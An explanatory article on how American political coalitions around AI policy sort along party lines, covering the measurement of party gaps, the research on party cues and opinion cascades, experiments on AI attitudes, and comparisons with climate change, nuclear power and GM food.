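# How and why political coalitions around AI sort along party lines

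## What does it mean for an issue to divide along party lines?

Voters, companies and governments disagree about how fast artificial intelligence (AI) should develop, who should control it and what rules should govern it. In the United States, some of these disagreements divide Democrats from Republicans, while others divide members within each party. Political scientists call it partisan sorting when people or politicians who share a party come to share a position on an issue and to differ from the other party. For example, the issue of licensing AI developers would have sorted if Democrats came to favor licenses and Republicans came to oppose them, whether or not anyone's opinion became more extreme.

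Polarization is the movement of opinions towards opposed extremes, and it can happen without sorting. If people who once wanted moderate oversight of AI split into a camp that wants a ban and a camp that wants no rules, opinion has polarized, even if both parties are equally represented in each camp. The political scientist Fiorina separates the two processes in *The Political Parties Have Sorted* with an invented electorate of 300 people. The table uses Fiorina's numbers but replaces the original liberals and conservatives with people who want strict rules for AI and people who want few.

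| | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 70 strict, 30 few | 100 in the middle | 30 strict, 70 few |
| Polarization alone | 105 strict, 45 few | none | 45 strict, 105 few |
| Sorting alone | 100 strict | 100 in the middle | 100 few |
| Both together | 150 strict | none | 150 few |

Under polarization alone, the middle disappears, but 30 percent of each party still dissents, as at the start. Sorting alone leaves the overall mix of opinions in the electorate unchanged and only changes how those opinions are distributed between the parties. Real electorates can sort when people adopt their party's view, when they switch to the party that shares their own, or when voters die and are replaced by younger ones whose views and party fit together better. The research that Fiorina reviews suggests that people change their opinion more often than their party,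 although one study of abortion found the reverse.

Scholars still argue over whether the American public has polarized since the 1970s, though neither side disputes that it has sorted by party. Fiorina holds that it has not polarized. Abramowitz (2013), in *What If the Pundits Are Right After All?*, replied that several researchers had documented growing polarization among ordinary voters. Baldassarri and Gelman (2008) point out in *Partisans without Constraint* that part of the disagreement comes from how researchers divide the population. Opinion looks fairly stable across the population as a whole, while comparing Democrats with Republicans shows a widening divide.

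### Salience, ownership and cues

A party difference on an issue has little effect on elections if the issue has low salience, meaning that it matters little to voters when they choose whom to support. A Republican who wants strict AI rules may still vote for a candidate who opposes them, because prices or immigration matter more to that voter. Knox (2026), in *Exit polls of 2026 voters find Democrats had edge on almost all*, reported from NBC's exit polls that economic questions concerned voters most in that November's elections. Low salience also helps to explain why people stay in a party that disagrees with them. Fiorina gives it as part of the reason many partisans tolerate their own party's stance on abortion.

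Issue ownership is voters' settled belief that one party handles an issue better than the other. Democrats have this kind of advantage on health care, where Quinnipiac University's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) put them ahead by 55 percent to 31. The same September poll had them ahead on AI by 42 to 29, but another 29 percent saw no difference or gave no opinion, about twice the share for health care. Two weeks earlier, Rothschild's *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (2026) had reported a New York Times/Siena poll with Republicans ahead by 42 to 40, within the margin of error. Because the polls differ on which party leads, they are weak evidence of a settled belief. In October, Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) found only a small Democratic advantage, with many people unsure or trusting neither party.

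Voters who know little about an issue often look to people they already trust. A party cue is a signal from leaders or fellow partisans about which position belongs to their party, such as President Trump's public enthusiasm for AI. In an opinion cascade, later people follow the visible positions of earlier ones, so small early differences grow. Macy, Deri and colleagues (2019) reproduced such cascades in online experiments, reported in *Opinion cascades and the unpredictability of partisan polarization*.

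### How much does a party gap explain?

The simplest measure of sorting is the party gap, g, which is the difference in percentage points between the shares of two parties' supporters who hold a view. Macy and colleagues computed it as the share of Democrats who agree with a statement minus the share of Republicans who do. The gap alone does not measure how much of a population's disagreement is between the parties and how much is within them.

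A correlation comes closer. Fiorina and Abrams (2008), in *Political Polarization in the American Public*, describe party sorting as a rising correlation between policy views and party, and Baldassarri and Gelman track the same quantity issue by issue. The square of a correlation is the share of variation that one variable accounts for in another. For a yes/no question and two parties of equal size, it takes a simple form:

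**share of variation explained by party = g² / (4p(1−p))**

p is the overall share of people who say yes, and both g and p are fractions, so 20 points is 0.2. The formula comes from counting each yes as 1 and each no as 0, which gives the answers a total variance of p(1−p). One party's average is g/2 above p and the other's is g/2 below it, so the variance between the parties is (g/2)², or g²/4. Dividing g²/4 by p(1−p) gives the formula.

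Suppose that 60 percent of Democrats and 40 percent of Republicans want licenses for AI developers. The gap between the parties, g, is 0.2, and the average of their levels of support, p, is 0.5. Party then explains 4 percent of the variation in opinion, and the other 96 percent is among members of the same party. A random Democrat and a random Republican would disagree 52 percent of the time, compared with 48 percent for two random members of the same party.

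Now let the shares be 90 percent and 10 percent. The gap is 0.8, and party explains 64 percent of the variance. A Democrat and a Republican would disagree 82 percent of the time, and two members of the same party would disagree 18 percent of the time. Because the formula squares the gap, party explains sixteen times as much when the gap is four times as wide.

A difference large enough for a headline can therefore leave most disagreement inside the parties. In May 2026, Axios (2026) ran the headline "GOP embraces AI over Dems" (the GOP is the Republican Party) above a Harris poll in which 44 percent of Republicans and 35 percent of Democrats said their opinion of AI had improved over the year. If the parties are equal in size, party explains less than 1 percent of the variation in those answers. Even on abortion, party leaves most of the variation unexplained. Among strong partisans in 2012,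 according to Fiorina, 60 percent of Democrats and 22 percent of Republicans said abortion should always be a matter of personal choice. By the same calculation, party explains about 15 percent of the variation in those answers.

A cross-cutting issue divides each party internally more than it divides the parties from each other. Taken literally, this covers any issue on which party explains less than half of the variation. In an evenly split public, that means any gap between the parties below about 71 percentage points, so abortion would qualify. The literal threshold is more useful in legislatures, where members of a party often vote nearly as a bloc. For voters, comparing one issue with another, or one year with the next, is more informative.

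A small gap between parties can also come from consensus. The Associated Press' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reported that worries about AI cross party lines. When nearly everyone agrees, the parties cannot differ much. If 96 percent of the combined members of two equal-sized parties say yes, the gap between the parties cannot exceed 8 points.

Because the formula squares the gap between the parties, it doesn't show when they trade positions. *Support for AI Development* (2024), a project that measures American opinion daily, recorded such a reversal, with Republican support for AI development overtaking Democratic support from December 2024. The formula also doesn't show which party moved. Fiorina finds that Democrats moved more on same-sex marriage and Republicans moved more on guns. Finally, the formula excludes independents, though as much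 as 40 percent of the American electorate claims to belong to neither party.

### Voters, legislators and organized groups

A weakly sorted public can still have a sharply divided legislature. If every legislator voted as most of their party's supporters wanted, the 60–40 public in the example above would produce a straight party-line vote. It therefore matters whether one is measuring the sorting of voters, legislators or organized groups. Voters hold opinions, often loosely, and reveal them in polls and elections. Legislators take recorded positions. Organized groups, such as companies, unions, advocacy organizations and donors, supply money, arguments and witnesses, and some work with both parties.

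These groups can sort decades apart. Fiorina argues that politicians and activists generally sort first and the attentive part of the public follows. Delegates to the parties' presidential conventions had begun to diverge on abortion before the Supreme Court's *Roe v. Wade* decision of 1973, but ordinary Democrats and Republicans took nearly two decades more to divide the same way, and never did so fully. A long-running survey asks in which of six circumstances abortion should be legal. In 2012, the Democratic platform amounted to roughly "all six" and the Republican platform to "none", while Democratic voters averaged 4.5 and Republican voters 3.5.

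US officials divided by party over what to do about AI sooner than over the problems it poses. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) compared surveys from 2022 and 2023 and found that Democrats and Republicans expected similar effects from AI but differed more on what government should do. *How New Issues Become Polarized*, by Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, found a similar pattern among 129 state legislators surveyed in late 2021 and early 2022. About 65 percent preferred to start regulating AI now, with no significant difference by party, but 67 percent of Democrats and 38 percent of Republicans favored formal government regulation over softer oversight. Only about 2 percent of the legislators invited took part, so the exact figures deserve some caution.

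Organized groups may have good reasons not to sort along party lines. A company that needs friendly laws in both Republican and Democratic states gains little from siding with one party. Meta, the owner of Facebook, launched a super PAC, a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates. Future Caucus' *Lawmakers face mounting tech opposition over AI rules* reported that Meta chose a Republican strategist and a Democratic consulting firm to run the committee, which was set up to elect AI-friendly state politicians.

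Two loose coalitions also only partly match party lines. The tech right consists of investors, executives and politicians allied with the Republican Party who favor fast AI development and few rules. AI populists are politicians and groups, on the left or right, who oppose the power of AI companies on behalf of workers, families or local communities. A Republican populist and a Republican investor can support the same president but want opposite AI laws.

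### One label, many issues

"AI" covers questions that have little in common except the technology. Automation raises the question of who bears the losses when software does people's jobs. Data centers, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI models, raise local questions about land, water and electricity bills. AI safety is the effort to prevent severe harm from advanced AI systems, including loss of human control and catastrophic misuse. An open model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, and people disagree about whether releasing such models spreads power or danger. Whether AI systems could themselves have rights is a different kind of question. *Investigating the politics and content of US state artificial intelligence legislation* observes that AI has so many facets that nobody can tell in advance which will cause the most intense conflict.

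Some facets of AI policy already have a partisan history. Jacobson and colleagues found that an AI bill tends to take on the alignments of its policy subsystem, the established set of committees, interest groups and arguments around a field such as policing or insurance. Idaho's legislature unanimously passed a 2019 bill to make the software that courts use to assess defendants before trial more transparent, whereas a 2021 Colorado bill on algorithms in insurance pricing passed on a party-line vote.

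It remains open whether AI issues sort by party one at a time or together. Baldassarri and Gelman examined American surveys from 1972 to 2004 and found that opinions on many issues became more closely tied to party, while opinions on different issues hardly became more closely tied to each other. If AI follows that pattern, a voter's view of data centers would do little to predict their view of open models, even after both issues had begun to sort. Schmidt, Carmines and Sniderman (2025), in *The Political Dynamics of Partisan Polarization*, argue that the partisans who did polarize, mostly over the last twenty years, did so across whole policy domains. If AI became such a domain, its issues could sort together. Until then, a single survey question about "AI" can hide party gaps, because a 20-point Democratic lead on one issue and a 20-point Republican lead on another can average out to zero.

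### American institutions and other party systems

Most American elections fill one seat per district, which favors two large parties. Scholars long expected such parties to be broad and overlapping. Fiorina argues that the American parties have instead come to resemble the ideologically distinct parties of proportional systems, and that neither now represents voters in the middle. Activists have extra influence in primaries, where a party's voters choose its candidates, and Baldassarri and Gelman note that activists tend to hold more radical views than the average citizen. A legislator may therefore have more to fear from a committed minority inside the party than from the general public.

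*Technology Federalism* (Kohler, 2025) describes states as regulators of first resort on technologies where Congress has been slow to legislate, so an issue can divide along party lines in one state legislature and stay bipartisan in another. Congress can override states through preemption, a federal law or order that blocks them from making or enforcing their own rules, and this creates a separate dispute about who should regulate. Congressional votes make party divisions easy to count, but party leaders largely decide which questions reach a vote, and the voting record doesn't show how members would divide on the rest.

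With five or six parties, there is no single gap to report. In Germany, *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) predicted that Green supporters would stand out by endorsing AI content moderation on every ground, and that supporters of the other parties would not differ systematically. For such cases, a more general version of the formula averages each party's squared distance from the overall share p, weighted by party size, and divides the result by p(1−p). If five parties are equal in size, with support at 50 percent in four of them and 80 percent in the other, the widest gap is 30 points, but party explains only about 6 percent of the variation.

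Researchers who compare many countries often ask people to place themselves on a left–right scale instead. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of countries including Brazil, India and South Africa, found no effect of political ideology on support for AI regulation. The scale makes countries comparable, but it can miss the view of a party like the Greens when other parties on the left do not share it.

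## Why do parties take opposite sides on a new issue?

A new technology can fit the principles of either party. Democrats could support licenses for AI developers to protect the public from powerful companies, or oppose them because large companies can afford licenses more easily than small ones. Republicans could oppose licenses as government interference, or support them to protect families and national security. According to Jacobson and colleagues, AI had no established party cues or settled coalitions when American states began to legislate on it.

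Political scientists and psychologists have offered at least six explanations of how parties end up on opposite sides. Voters may copy their leaders. Politicians may divide first and pull voters along over decades, or organized groups may recruit a party to their cause. One side of the issue may appeal more to people with certain values, or the people who gain from a technology may belong to a different party from those who lose. Finally, the split may result from chance. Several of these explanations can hold at once, but researchers can test them because they differ in who has to move first.

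### Leaders, politicians and organized groups

Zaller's *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992) starts from the premise that most people think little about most issues. They hold a mix of considerations for and against a policy and answer survey questions with whichever come to mind. Political news supplies many of these considerations. People who follow politics closely hear more of them but also know enough to reject those from the other side. Attentive people in both parties therefore move in the same direction when the parties' leaders agree. When the leaders disagree, attentive partisans move apart, while people who ignore politics hardly change. Macy and colleagues retell one of Zaller's examples, in which ordinary Republicans abruptly changed their minds about wage and price controls after President Nixon, a Republican, imposed them in 1971.

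If a single survey finds that Democratic voters and Democratic candidates both favor AI licenses, it can't show whether the voters adopted the candidates' position or chose the candidates because of it. Lenz's *Follow the Leader?* (2012) addressed this problem by using repeated interviews with the same people, before and after an issue became prominent. Lenz found that few voters switched to the candidate who shared their view of a policy. More often, they learned where their preferred candidate stood and then adopted that position.

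Carmines and Stimson's *Issue Evolution* (1989) describes a slower process, using the example of race. In the 1950s, the parties in Congress did not differ clearly on civil rights, because Southern Democrats opposed laws that many Northern Democrats supported. The difference grew from the late 1950s and became much plainer in 1964, when the Republican presidential nominee, Barry Goldwater, opposed the Civil Rights Act. Voters gradually noticed that the parties had diverged, and then began to divide too. Some of the change came from new politicians and voters replacing old ones. Carmines and Stimson compare issues to species, since many appear but few survive long enough to change the parties. Fiorina describes the same order of events for abortion.

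*A Theory of Political Parties* (2012), by Bawn, Cohen and colleagues, gives voters a smaller role. It defines a party as a coalition of interest groups and activists who want specific policies and cooperate to nominate candidates who will deliver them. Most voters don't follow politics closely enough to notice when a candidate's positions differ somewhat from what they want, so the groups have room to pursue their own goals.

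Karol found in *Party Position Change in American Politics* (2009) that politicians tend to change position when a group inside their party changes its demands, or when the party tries to bring in a new group. Democrats, for example, became more skeptical of free trade after labor unions did. Karol also found that sitting politicians often change their own positions, so a party can shift faster than it could by replacing them.

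If interest groups shape the parties' positions on AI, the parties could divide while voters are still indifferent. Unions could press Democrats to limit automation, and investors could press Republicans to keep rules to a minimum. A company that supports politicians in both parties, as Meta does, would instead push both parties toward the same position.

### Values and material interests

In *Fixing the communications failure* (2010), Kahan argues that people tend to endorse whichever position strengthens their ties to the people who matter to them. Kahan classifies people by whether they prefer hierarchy or equality, and whether they put the individual or the community first. In a 2009 experiment on nanotechnology, Kahan and colleagues found that these groups differed little among people who had received no information about it. Among people who had read balanced information, the groups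 disagreed about whether the benefits outweighed the risks, even though no party leader had told them which side to take.

The effects of values and party cues can be hard to tell apart. *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* found that supporters of the Democrats in the United States and the Greens in Germany were more likely than others to favor all four kinds of AI content moderation in its survey, including moderation for safety and against bias. The paper attributes this to cues because the pattern resembles what leaders of those parties say. But people who worry about bias may have joined these parties for that reason and reached the same view of AI without any leader's help. Women also favored moderation more than men did, particularly for safety, which suggests that experience of online harassment may matter too.

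Material interests can divide parties more directly. If AI threatens the jobs of people in one party and enriches people in the other, the parties have a reason to disagree even if their members share the same values. *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes a survey of about 6,000 American and Canadian adults by Borwein and colleagues. People who expected AI to replace workers and harm consumers preferred policies that delay or prevent job losses, including heavy regulation and bans. More optimistic people preferred retraining and education. These beliefs aligned with existing political preferences.

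People can have beliefs about who will lose from AI without losing anything themselves. A Democrat with a secure job may expect mass unemployment because other Democrats do. People also seem to care about what causes a loss. *Voters Favor AI Over Offshoring, But Partisan Divides Are Growing* describes an experiment in which 6,000 Americans and Canadians weighed changes in jobs and prices that came either from AI or from moving work abroad. They preferred AI, although the cause should have made no difference if they cared only about jobs and prices.

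The table gives a prediction from each explanation and a result that would count against it.

| Explanation | Prediction for a new AI issue | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Party cues | Voters divide soon after leaders do, and attentive voters divide most | Voters keep their opinion when their own leaders take the other side |
| Issue evolution | Politicians divide years before voters | Voters divide while politicians still agree |
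| Organized groups | A party moves after a group in its coalition makes or changes a demand | A party keeps its position after its allied groups reverse theirs |
| Values | The same facts drive people with different values apart, even without leaders | The same facts move everyone in the same direction |
| Material interests | People who stand to lose oppose the technology, whichever party they support | Members of a party agree regardless of what they stand to lose |
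| Chance | The same population would divide differently if events began again | Repeated runs put the parties on the same sides |

### Ten parallel worlds

History can't be rerun, so testing the role of chance requires artificial populations. Macy and colleagues created ten in each of two experiments, first a survey of 2,271 people and then a prediction game with 2,310. They recruited equal numbers of American Democrats and Republicans through an online research platform.

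In both experiments, the researchers randomly assigned people to ten "worlds" of equal size. Every world used the same twenty statements about unfamiliar issues that could become controversial, including robot lawyers, licensed jurors and a ban on cryptocurrencies. The researchers had tested statements beforehand to find ones on which people had weak opinions and the parties differed little.

In two of the worlds, participants agreed or disagreed with each statement. In the other eight, they first saw which party had been more likely to agree so far in their own world. The statement appeared in blue if Democrats were ahead, red if Republicans were ahead and purple if they were level. The display did not show the size of the lead. Each answer updated what the next participant saw. Participants did not know about the other worlds.

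In the survey version, this small amount of information more than doubled the gap between the parties:

| | Without influence | With influence |
|---|---|---|
| Average party gap among strong partisans | 10 points | 29 points |
| Average party gap among other partisans | 8 points | 21 points |
| Answers in line with the person's own party | 51% | 62% |

Without influence, no statement produced a statistically significant gap between the parties. With influence, some worlds developed what looked like party platforms. In one of them, most Democrats agreed and most Republicans disagreed with the statements on robot lawyers, licensed jurors and group loyalty, while Republicans were the ones who agreed with those on great books, obedience and gas engines. A commentator in that world could probably have explained why Democrats would naturally favor robot lawyers.

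But on 13 of the 20 issues, the party that was more likely to agree in one world was more likely to disagree in another. Across pairs of influenced worlds, the more supportive party differed 49 percent of the time, about as often as expected from a coin toss. In 20 percent of the comparisons, the majorities in both parties changed sides.

The combinations of opinions were just as unstable. In two of the worlds, people who wanted to ban cryptocurrencies were less likely to believe that life would be better in 100 years, but in another they were more likely to believe it. How issues went together in one world explained, on average, only 3 percent of the variation in how they went together in another.

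The choices of the first few participants were the best predictor of the final sides. The party gap among the first ten participants in a world had a correlation of 0.67 with the gap among everyone who came later, explaining 45 percent of the variation. The gap in the worlds without influence had a correlation of only 0.18 with the gap in the influenced worlds, explaining 3 percent.

The second figure may be too low. Elsewhere in the same paper, Macy and colleagues report what seems to be the same correlation as 0.43, which is about 0.18 when squared. If 0.18 is already a squared correlation, uninfluenced opinion explains 18 percent of the variation, and early movers would still be the better guide, but by a smaller margin.

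### Why ten people can matter

Suppose that 52 percent of a party's supporters privately favor a proposal and 48 percent oppose it. If ten of them answer independently, the chance that four or fewer are in favor is:

**P(X ≤ 4) = Σ C(10, k) × 0.52ᵏ × 0.48¹⁰⁻ᵏ, for k = 0 to 4, which is about 0.33**

Here X is the number of people in favor, and C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose k people out of ten. A majority of the first ten respondents therefore opposes the proposal about 33 percent of the time, even though the party leans towards it. The ten split evenly another 24 percent of the time, and a majority favors the proposal only 43 percent of the time.

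The same number applies to a comparison between parties, which is what Macy's participants saw. If 52 percent of Democrats and 48 percent of Republicans privately agree with a statement, and the first ten respondents include five from each party, there is about a 33 percent chance that more of the Republicans will agree with it. Later participants would then see the statement in red and take it for a Republican position.

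Adding more independent respondents helps little when the lean is this weak. The chance of a misleading majority is still about 31 percent with 100 respondents and 10 percent with 1,000. A stronger lean helps far more. If supporters favor the proposal by 65 to 35, the majority among the first ten respondents is misleading only about 9 percent of the time.

In the second experiment, participants could win $100 by predicting which party would be more likely to agree with each statement. Before predicting, those in the influenced worlds had to choose an explanation for their party's position, such as ideology or history. Macy and colleagues expected this to strengthen the influence of earlier participants, but it weakened that influence. In the influenced worlds, 38 percent of predictions went against the trend participants had just seen, possibly because the task drew their attention to the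 content of the statement.

In the game, the order of the two correlations reversed. The final sides correlated at 0.69 with uninfluenced opinion and at 0.42 with the first ten participants' answers. Cascades still occurred, but an issue's content now predicted the final sides better than chance variation in the first few answers did.

### When does a head start last?

The experiment shows that chance can determine which side each party takes, but not how often this happens in politics. The researchers chose statements with weak prior leanings, so chance had more influence than it would on an issue like abortion. Participants had nothing to lose if a policy passed, and no interest groups or news media were involved. Macy and colleagues argue that some of these omissions made influence weaker than in ordinary life, since participants never talked to each other and saw no campaigns repeating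 the message.

Interest groups and real stakes could also reduce the role of chance. A union whose members may lose their jobs takes a position without waiting to see which party supports it. The early movers in politics are usually presidents, legislators, companies and activists, who take positions for their own reasons. If a party's donors persuade its leaders to oppose AI licenses, and voters then follow, the voters' behavior may look like a cascade even though its starting point wasn't random. A cascade can therefore amplify any of the other five causes.

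Gelastopoulos, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The marginal majority effect*, reanalyzed Macy's data to find out when a less appealing option can stay ahead. The difference in inherent appeal, d, is how much more often people choose the better-liked option when both options are equally popular. The marginal majority effect, M, is how much an option gains when it moves from slightly behind to slightly ahead. The less appealing option can keep its lead indefinitely if M is larger than d.

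In the 52–48 example, d is 0.04. Suppose that M is 0.2. The less popular side then attracts 38 percent of newcomers when it is just behind and 58 percent when it is just ahead. Because 58 percent is a majority, the lead can sustain itself. With a 65–35 lean and the same M, the weaker side would attract only 45 percent of newcomers even when it was just ahead, so a narrow lead would tend to disappear. When M exceeds d, the probability that the weaker side stays ahead is at least:

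**2(M − d)(1 − d) / [(1 − d)(1 − d + M) + 2M]**

For M = 0.2 and d = 0.04, this is about 20 percent.

On 19 of Macy's 20 statements, Gelastopoulos and colleagues found at least one world where the party naturally less inclined to agree ended up ahead. In an experiment on art and other matters of taste, the less attractive option began with a false lead of about 110 votes to 10, but lost it on all seven questions. In another, on trivia, the less appealing answer finished ahead in at least one trial on 13 of 30 questions. Across the three experiments, the naturally less favored side finished ahead at least once on 28 of the 29 questions where M was larger than d, and on only 5 of the 26 where it was not.

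The results differ partly because participants saw different information. In the experiment on taste, they saw the number of votes for each option. Macy's participants saw only which party was ahead, so a lead of one answer looked the same as a large one. Macy and colleagues chose this display because people usually know which party backs an idea without knowing how many of its members do. News reports that separate poll results by party can also widen the gap they describe. In three experiments with simulated polling charts, people who saw results separated this way moved their own opinions towards their party's position.

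Mathematical models suggest further limits on how much chance decides which side each party takes. *How out-group animosity can shape partisan divisions* models people as drawn to their own group's choices and repelled by the other group's. If both parties begin evenly split, a few people changing their minds can send the parties to opposite sides. But when everyone can see everyone else, the larger group can't fully adopt an option that began as the less popular one. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a small amount of randomness in individual behavior can even make cascades more predictable, because the result then depends less on who is in the group.

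### How strong are party cues?

In the usual party-cue experiment, researchers describe a real or invented policy and randomly vary which party or leader is said to support it. In Cohen's *Party over Policy* (2003), students judged welfare proposals mostly by which party backed them, even when a proposal contradicted their usual principles. Later experiments have found similar effects but also several limits.

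People follow President Trump's position on many issues. *Does issue importance attenuate partisan cue-taking?* reports that they are less likely to do so when an issue is personally important to them and his position goes against their ideology, as when he takes a liberal position in front of Republicans. If this holds for AI, cues from party leaders should affect people's views on a technical matter such as open models more than parents' views on what chatbots may say to children.

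Partisans also respond to cues from the other party. Hertz (2021) describes work by Fowler and Howell in which partisans updated their beliefs in response to leaders of both parties. *Uncertain Signals* (Ma and Miles, 2025) reports two experiments in which a party's opposition to an invented trade agreement reduced support for the agreement. *Concede or Resist?* reports experiments with more than 1,000 local officials, who were much more opposed to preemption by their state when the other party controlled the state government. These experiments with officials were not about AI, but they suggest that people's views of who should regulate can depend on who currently holds that power.

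Outside experiments, people rarely see a party cue without other information. Skytte's *The Effect of Real-news Party Cues* (2025) tested cues as they appear in actual news reports, which also contain information about the policy, and found that they barely changed people's views. The NOMIS Foundation's *Policy over party* (2026) describes a study in which clear information about a policy weakened the influence of party, while encouraging people to think harder made no measurable difference. Large effects in experiments with invented, sparsely described policies may therefore overstate how much a leader can sway opinion once an issue has received extensive coverage.

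### What happens when the subject is AI?

In a direct test, researchers would tell people, at random, that either Democrats or Republicans support a particular AI bill, then ask what they think of it. The closest experiments on AI vary something else, such as the argument, the messenger or the supposed politics of a chatbot.

The largest of these studies, *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026), left party out. It surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. Some read a statement by an invented politician who was optimistic, pessimistic or balanced about AI and automation, while a control group read none. Everyone then said whether politicians should intervene, and whether they would sign one of three petitions, which were also optimistic, pessimistic or balanced.

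The pessimistic statement raised demand for intervention by 6.7 percentage points, while the optimistic one reduced it by 2.6. But the statements didn't polarize people. The optimistic statement mainly affected people who had been pessimistic, and the pessimistic one raised concern about jobs mostly among optimists. The optimistic and balanced statements also reduced willingness to sign any petition by about 3 points, while the pessimistic one had no significant effect. Battiston and colleagues argue that this gives parties little reason to campaign on AI, particularly while nobody knows who will gain or lose in the long term.

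These results count somewhat against the idea that values divide people as soon as they hear about a technology, since the effects did not differ significantly by political ideology. They are less informative about party cues, because participants had no party to follow. The statements did, however, increase polarization among people over 65, people who disliked technology and people whose jobs were highly exposed to AI. The effect on people with exposed jobs is what one might expect if material interests matter, but the statements did not make people more worried about losing their own jobs. When the researchers questioned 2,991 of the participants again about two months later, they found no remaining effect on policy views, so a single speech is unlikely to produce a lasting division.

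In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) varied both the message and the messenger in an experiment with 2,142 Americans. A positive account of AI's environmental effects reduced support for regulation. Whether the account came from a scientist or a journalist made little difference. But neither messenger belonged to a party, and a senator might have had more influence.

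Linking an AI to a political party can change how people respond to it. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), ChatGPT tried to talk 2,144 Americans out of an economic misconception they held. Some participants first read a warning that ChatGPT's training data favored the other party. In the stronger version of this warning, Democrats also saw Sam Altman, the head of the company behind ChatGPT, with Trump, while Republicans saw him with the former House speaker Nancy Pelosi.

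The stronger warning made ChatGPT 28 percent less persuasive. Without a warning, 34 percent of people completely reversed their view, compared with 22 percent of those who received the stronger warning. People who received it also wrote more and argued back more. They became slightly less trusting of AI chatbots in general and less willing to let politicians use AI to gather information on policy. The effects on persuasion were similar in both parties. A party label can therefore change attitudes towards AI among both Democrats and Republicans, though DiGiuseppe and Robison did not test whether it changes support for a law.

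*Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024) comes closer to policy by asking Americans about regulation and an immediate halt to the development of powerful AI. Before asking, it told some of them about deceptive uses of AI by Democratic candidates and others about deceptive uses by Republicans. This design can show whether people excuse their own party's use of AI, but the parties in the experiment only use AI and take no position on how to govern it.

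Polls on preemption offer a rough substitute for the missing experiment. In December 2025, the advocacy group Demand Progress (2025) asked about a bill in Congress to stop states from regulating AI. About 57 percent of Democrats opposed it when the question named no politician. When told that Trump and some Republicans were behind the bill, 71 percent said their leaders should oppose it. Party cues would produce an increase, but the same people answered both questions, and the second was about what Democratic leaders should do, so the wording may account for some or all of the difference.

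Republican voters did not simply follow their leaders on the same issue. *New Poll Shows Americans Overwhelmingly Oppose Federal Preemption of State AI Regulations*, the Institute for Family Studies' summary of its 2025 survey, reports that 43 percent of Trump voters opposed adding preemption to the annual defense bill, 25 percent supported it, and 32 percent were unsure. The White House had signaled support for preemption by the time of the survey, but some of these voters may not have known that. If voters follow cues, support should have risen as the president's position became better known.

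Support for AI may also depend on which party is in power. When Republican support for AI development overtook Democratic support in December 2024, Republicans had just won the presidency and both houses of Congress. *Support for AI Development* suggests that people may be more comfortable with a powerful technology when their own party controls the government. Unlike copying a leader's opinion, this doesn't require the leader to express one. If this explanation is right, the parties should trade places again when control of the government changes, whereas a division based on values should persist.

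An experiment that began in August 2026 was designed to separate the effects of cultural identity from those of economic interest. Wang (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization*, planned to have some participants reflect on their economic group, others on their cultural group and the rest on neither. All would then divide $100 among organizations that address different consequences of AI, and give their views on policies such as job retraining and measures against discrimination. If cultural identity is what divides people, reflecting on it should widen their differences more than reflecting on economic identity does. With 600 to 800 participants, the experiment can reliably detect only fairly large differences, of about half a standard deviation, in how the two sides of an identity respond.

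## Which earlier technologies became party issues, and which did not?

Climate change divides Democrats from Republicans about as sharply as any issue in American politics. Nuclear power divides them much less, and genetically modified (GM) food hardly divides them at all. The vaccine against human papillomavirus (HPV), a sexually transmitted virus that can cause cancer, became a political fight when states tried to require it for schoolgirls. Nanotechnology, which engineers materials at a scale of billionths of a meter, never became a public dispute, although an experiment suggested it could.

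| | Party gap among voters | First to act | Organized interests | Policy in dispute | Sorted today? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 4 points in 1997, 54 in 2026 | Groups and politicians | Environmentalists with Democrats, fossil fuel companies with Republicans | Energy taxes, emission limits | Strongly |
| Nuclear power | 16 points in 2020, 17 in 2025 | Activists | Environmentalists against, industry for | Licenses, subsidies | Weakly |
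| GM food | 1 point in 2016 | Consumer groups | Allies in both parties | Labels | No |
| HPV vaccine | No regular measure | Manufacturer and state politicians | Religious conservatives against mandates | School mandates | Partly |
| Nanotechnology | No regular measure | Scientists and officials | No major group in either party | Research funding | No |

The gaps are in the shares of people who say the effects of global warming have begun, who want more nuclear plants, and who think GM food is worse for health than other food.

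### Congress divided before voters did

In the early 1970s, both parties supported environmental laws. President Nixon, a Republican, proposed the Environmental Protection Agency and signed the Endangered Species Act. *Party Polarization on Environmental Issues* (Karol 2018) tracks how the parties' positions changed, using scores from the League of Conservation Voters (LCV), an environmental group. The LCV scores members of Congress from 0 to 100 by how often they vote the way it wants. In 1969 and 1970, most members had mixed records. Democrats scored higher on average, but many from the South and West voted against the group's wishes, while moderate Republicans from the Northeast often voted with it.

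The gap then widened for decades. The table combines average scores from Dykstra's *Keeping score on the environment* (2021) and *Meet the Zeroes*, the Society of Environmental Journalists' *Partisan Divide in Congress Wider Than Ever on Environmental Issues*, and Eos' *Environmental Ratings Lowest Ever for Congressional Republicans*.

| Year | Chamber | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
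| 1980 | House | 54 | 37 | 17 |
| 1990 | House | 68 | 40 | 28 |
| 2016 | House | 94 | 5 | 89 |
| 1990 | Senate | 65 | 32 | 33 |
| 2016 | Senate | 96 | 14 | 82 |
| 2017 | Senate | 93 | 1 | 92 |

These scores probably exaggerate the division. The League of Conservation Voters leaves out nearly all votes on which the parties agreed and chooses ones that distinguish friends from opponents, according to its *2025 Scorecard Report*. In 2025 it also counted votes on presidential nominees and on a bill that would make it harder to register to vote. A Republican can therefore lose points for votes that aren't about pollution. Still, the choice of votes can hardly explain the whole rise from 17 points to 89.

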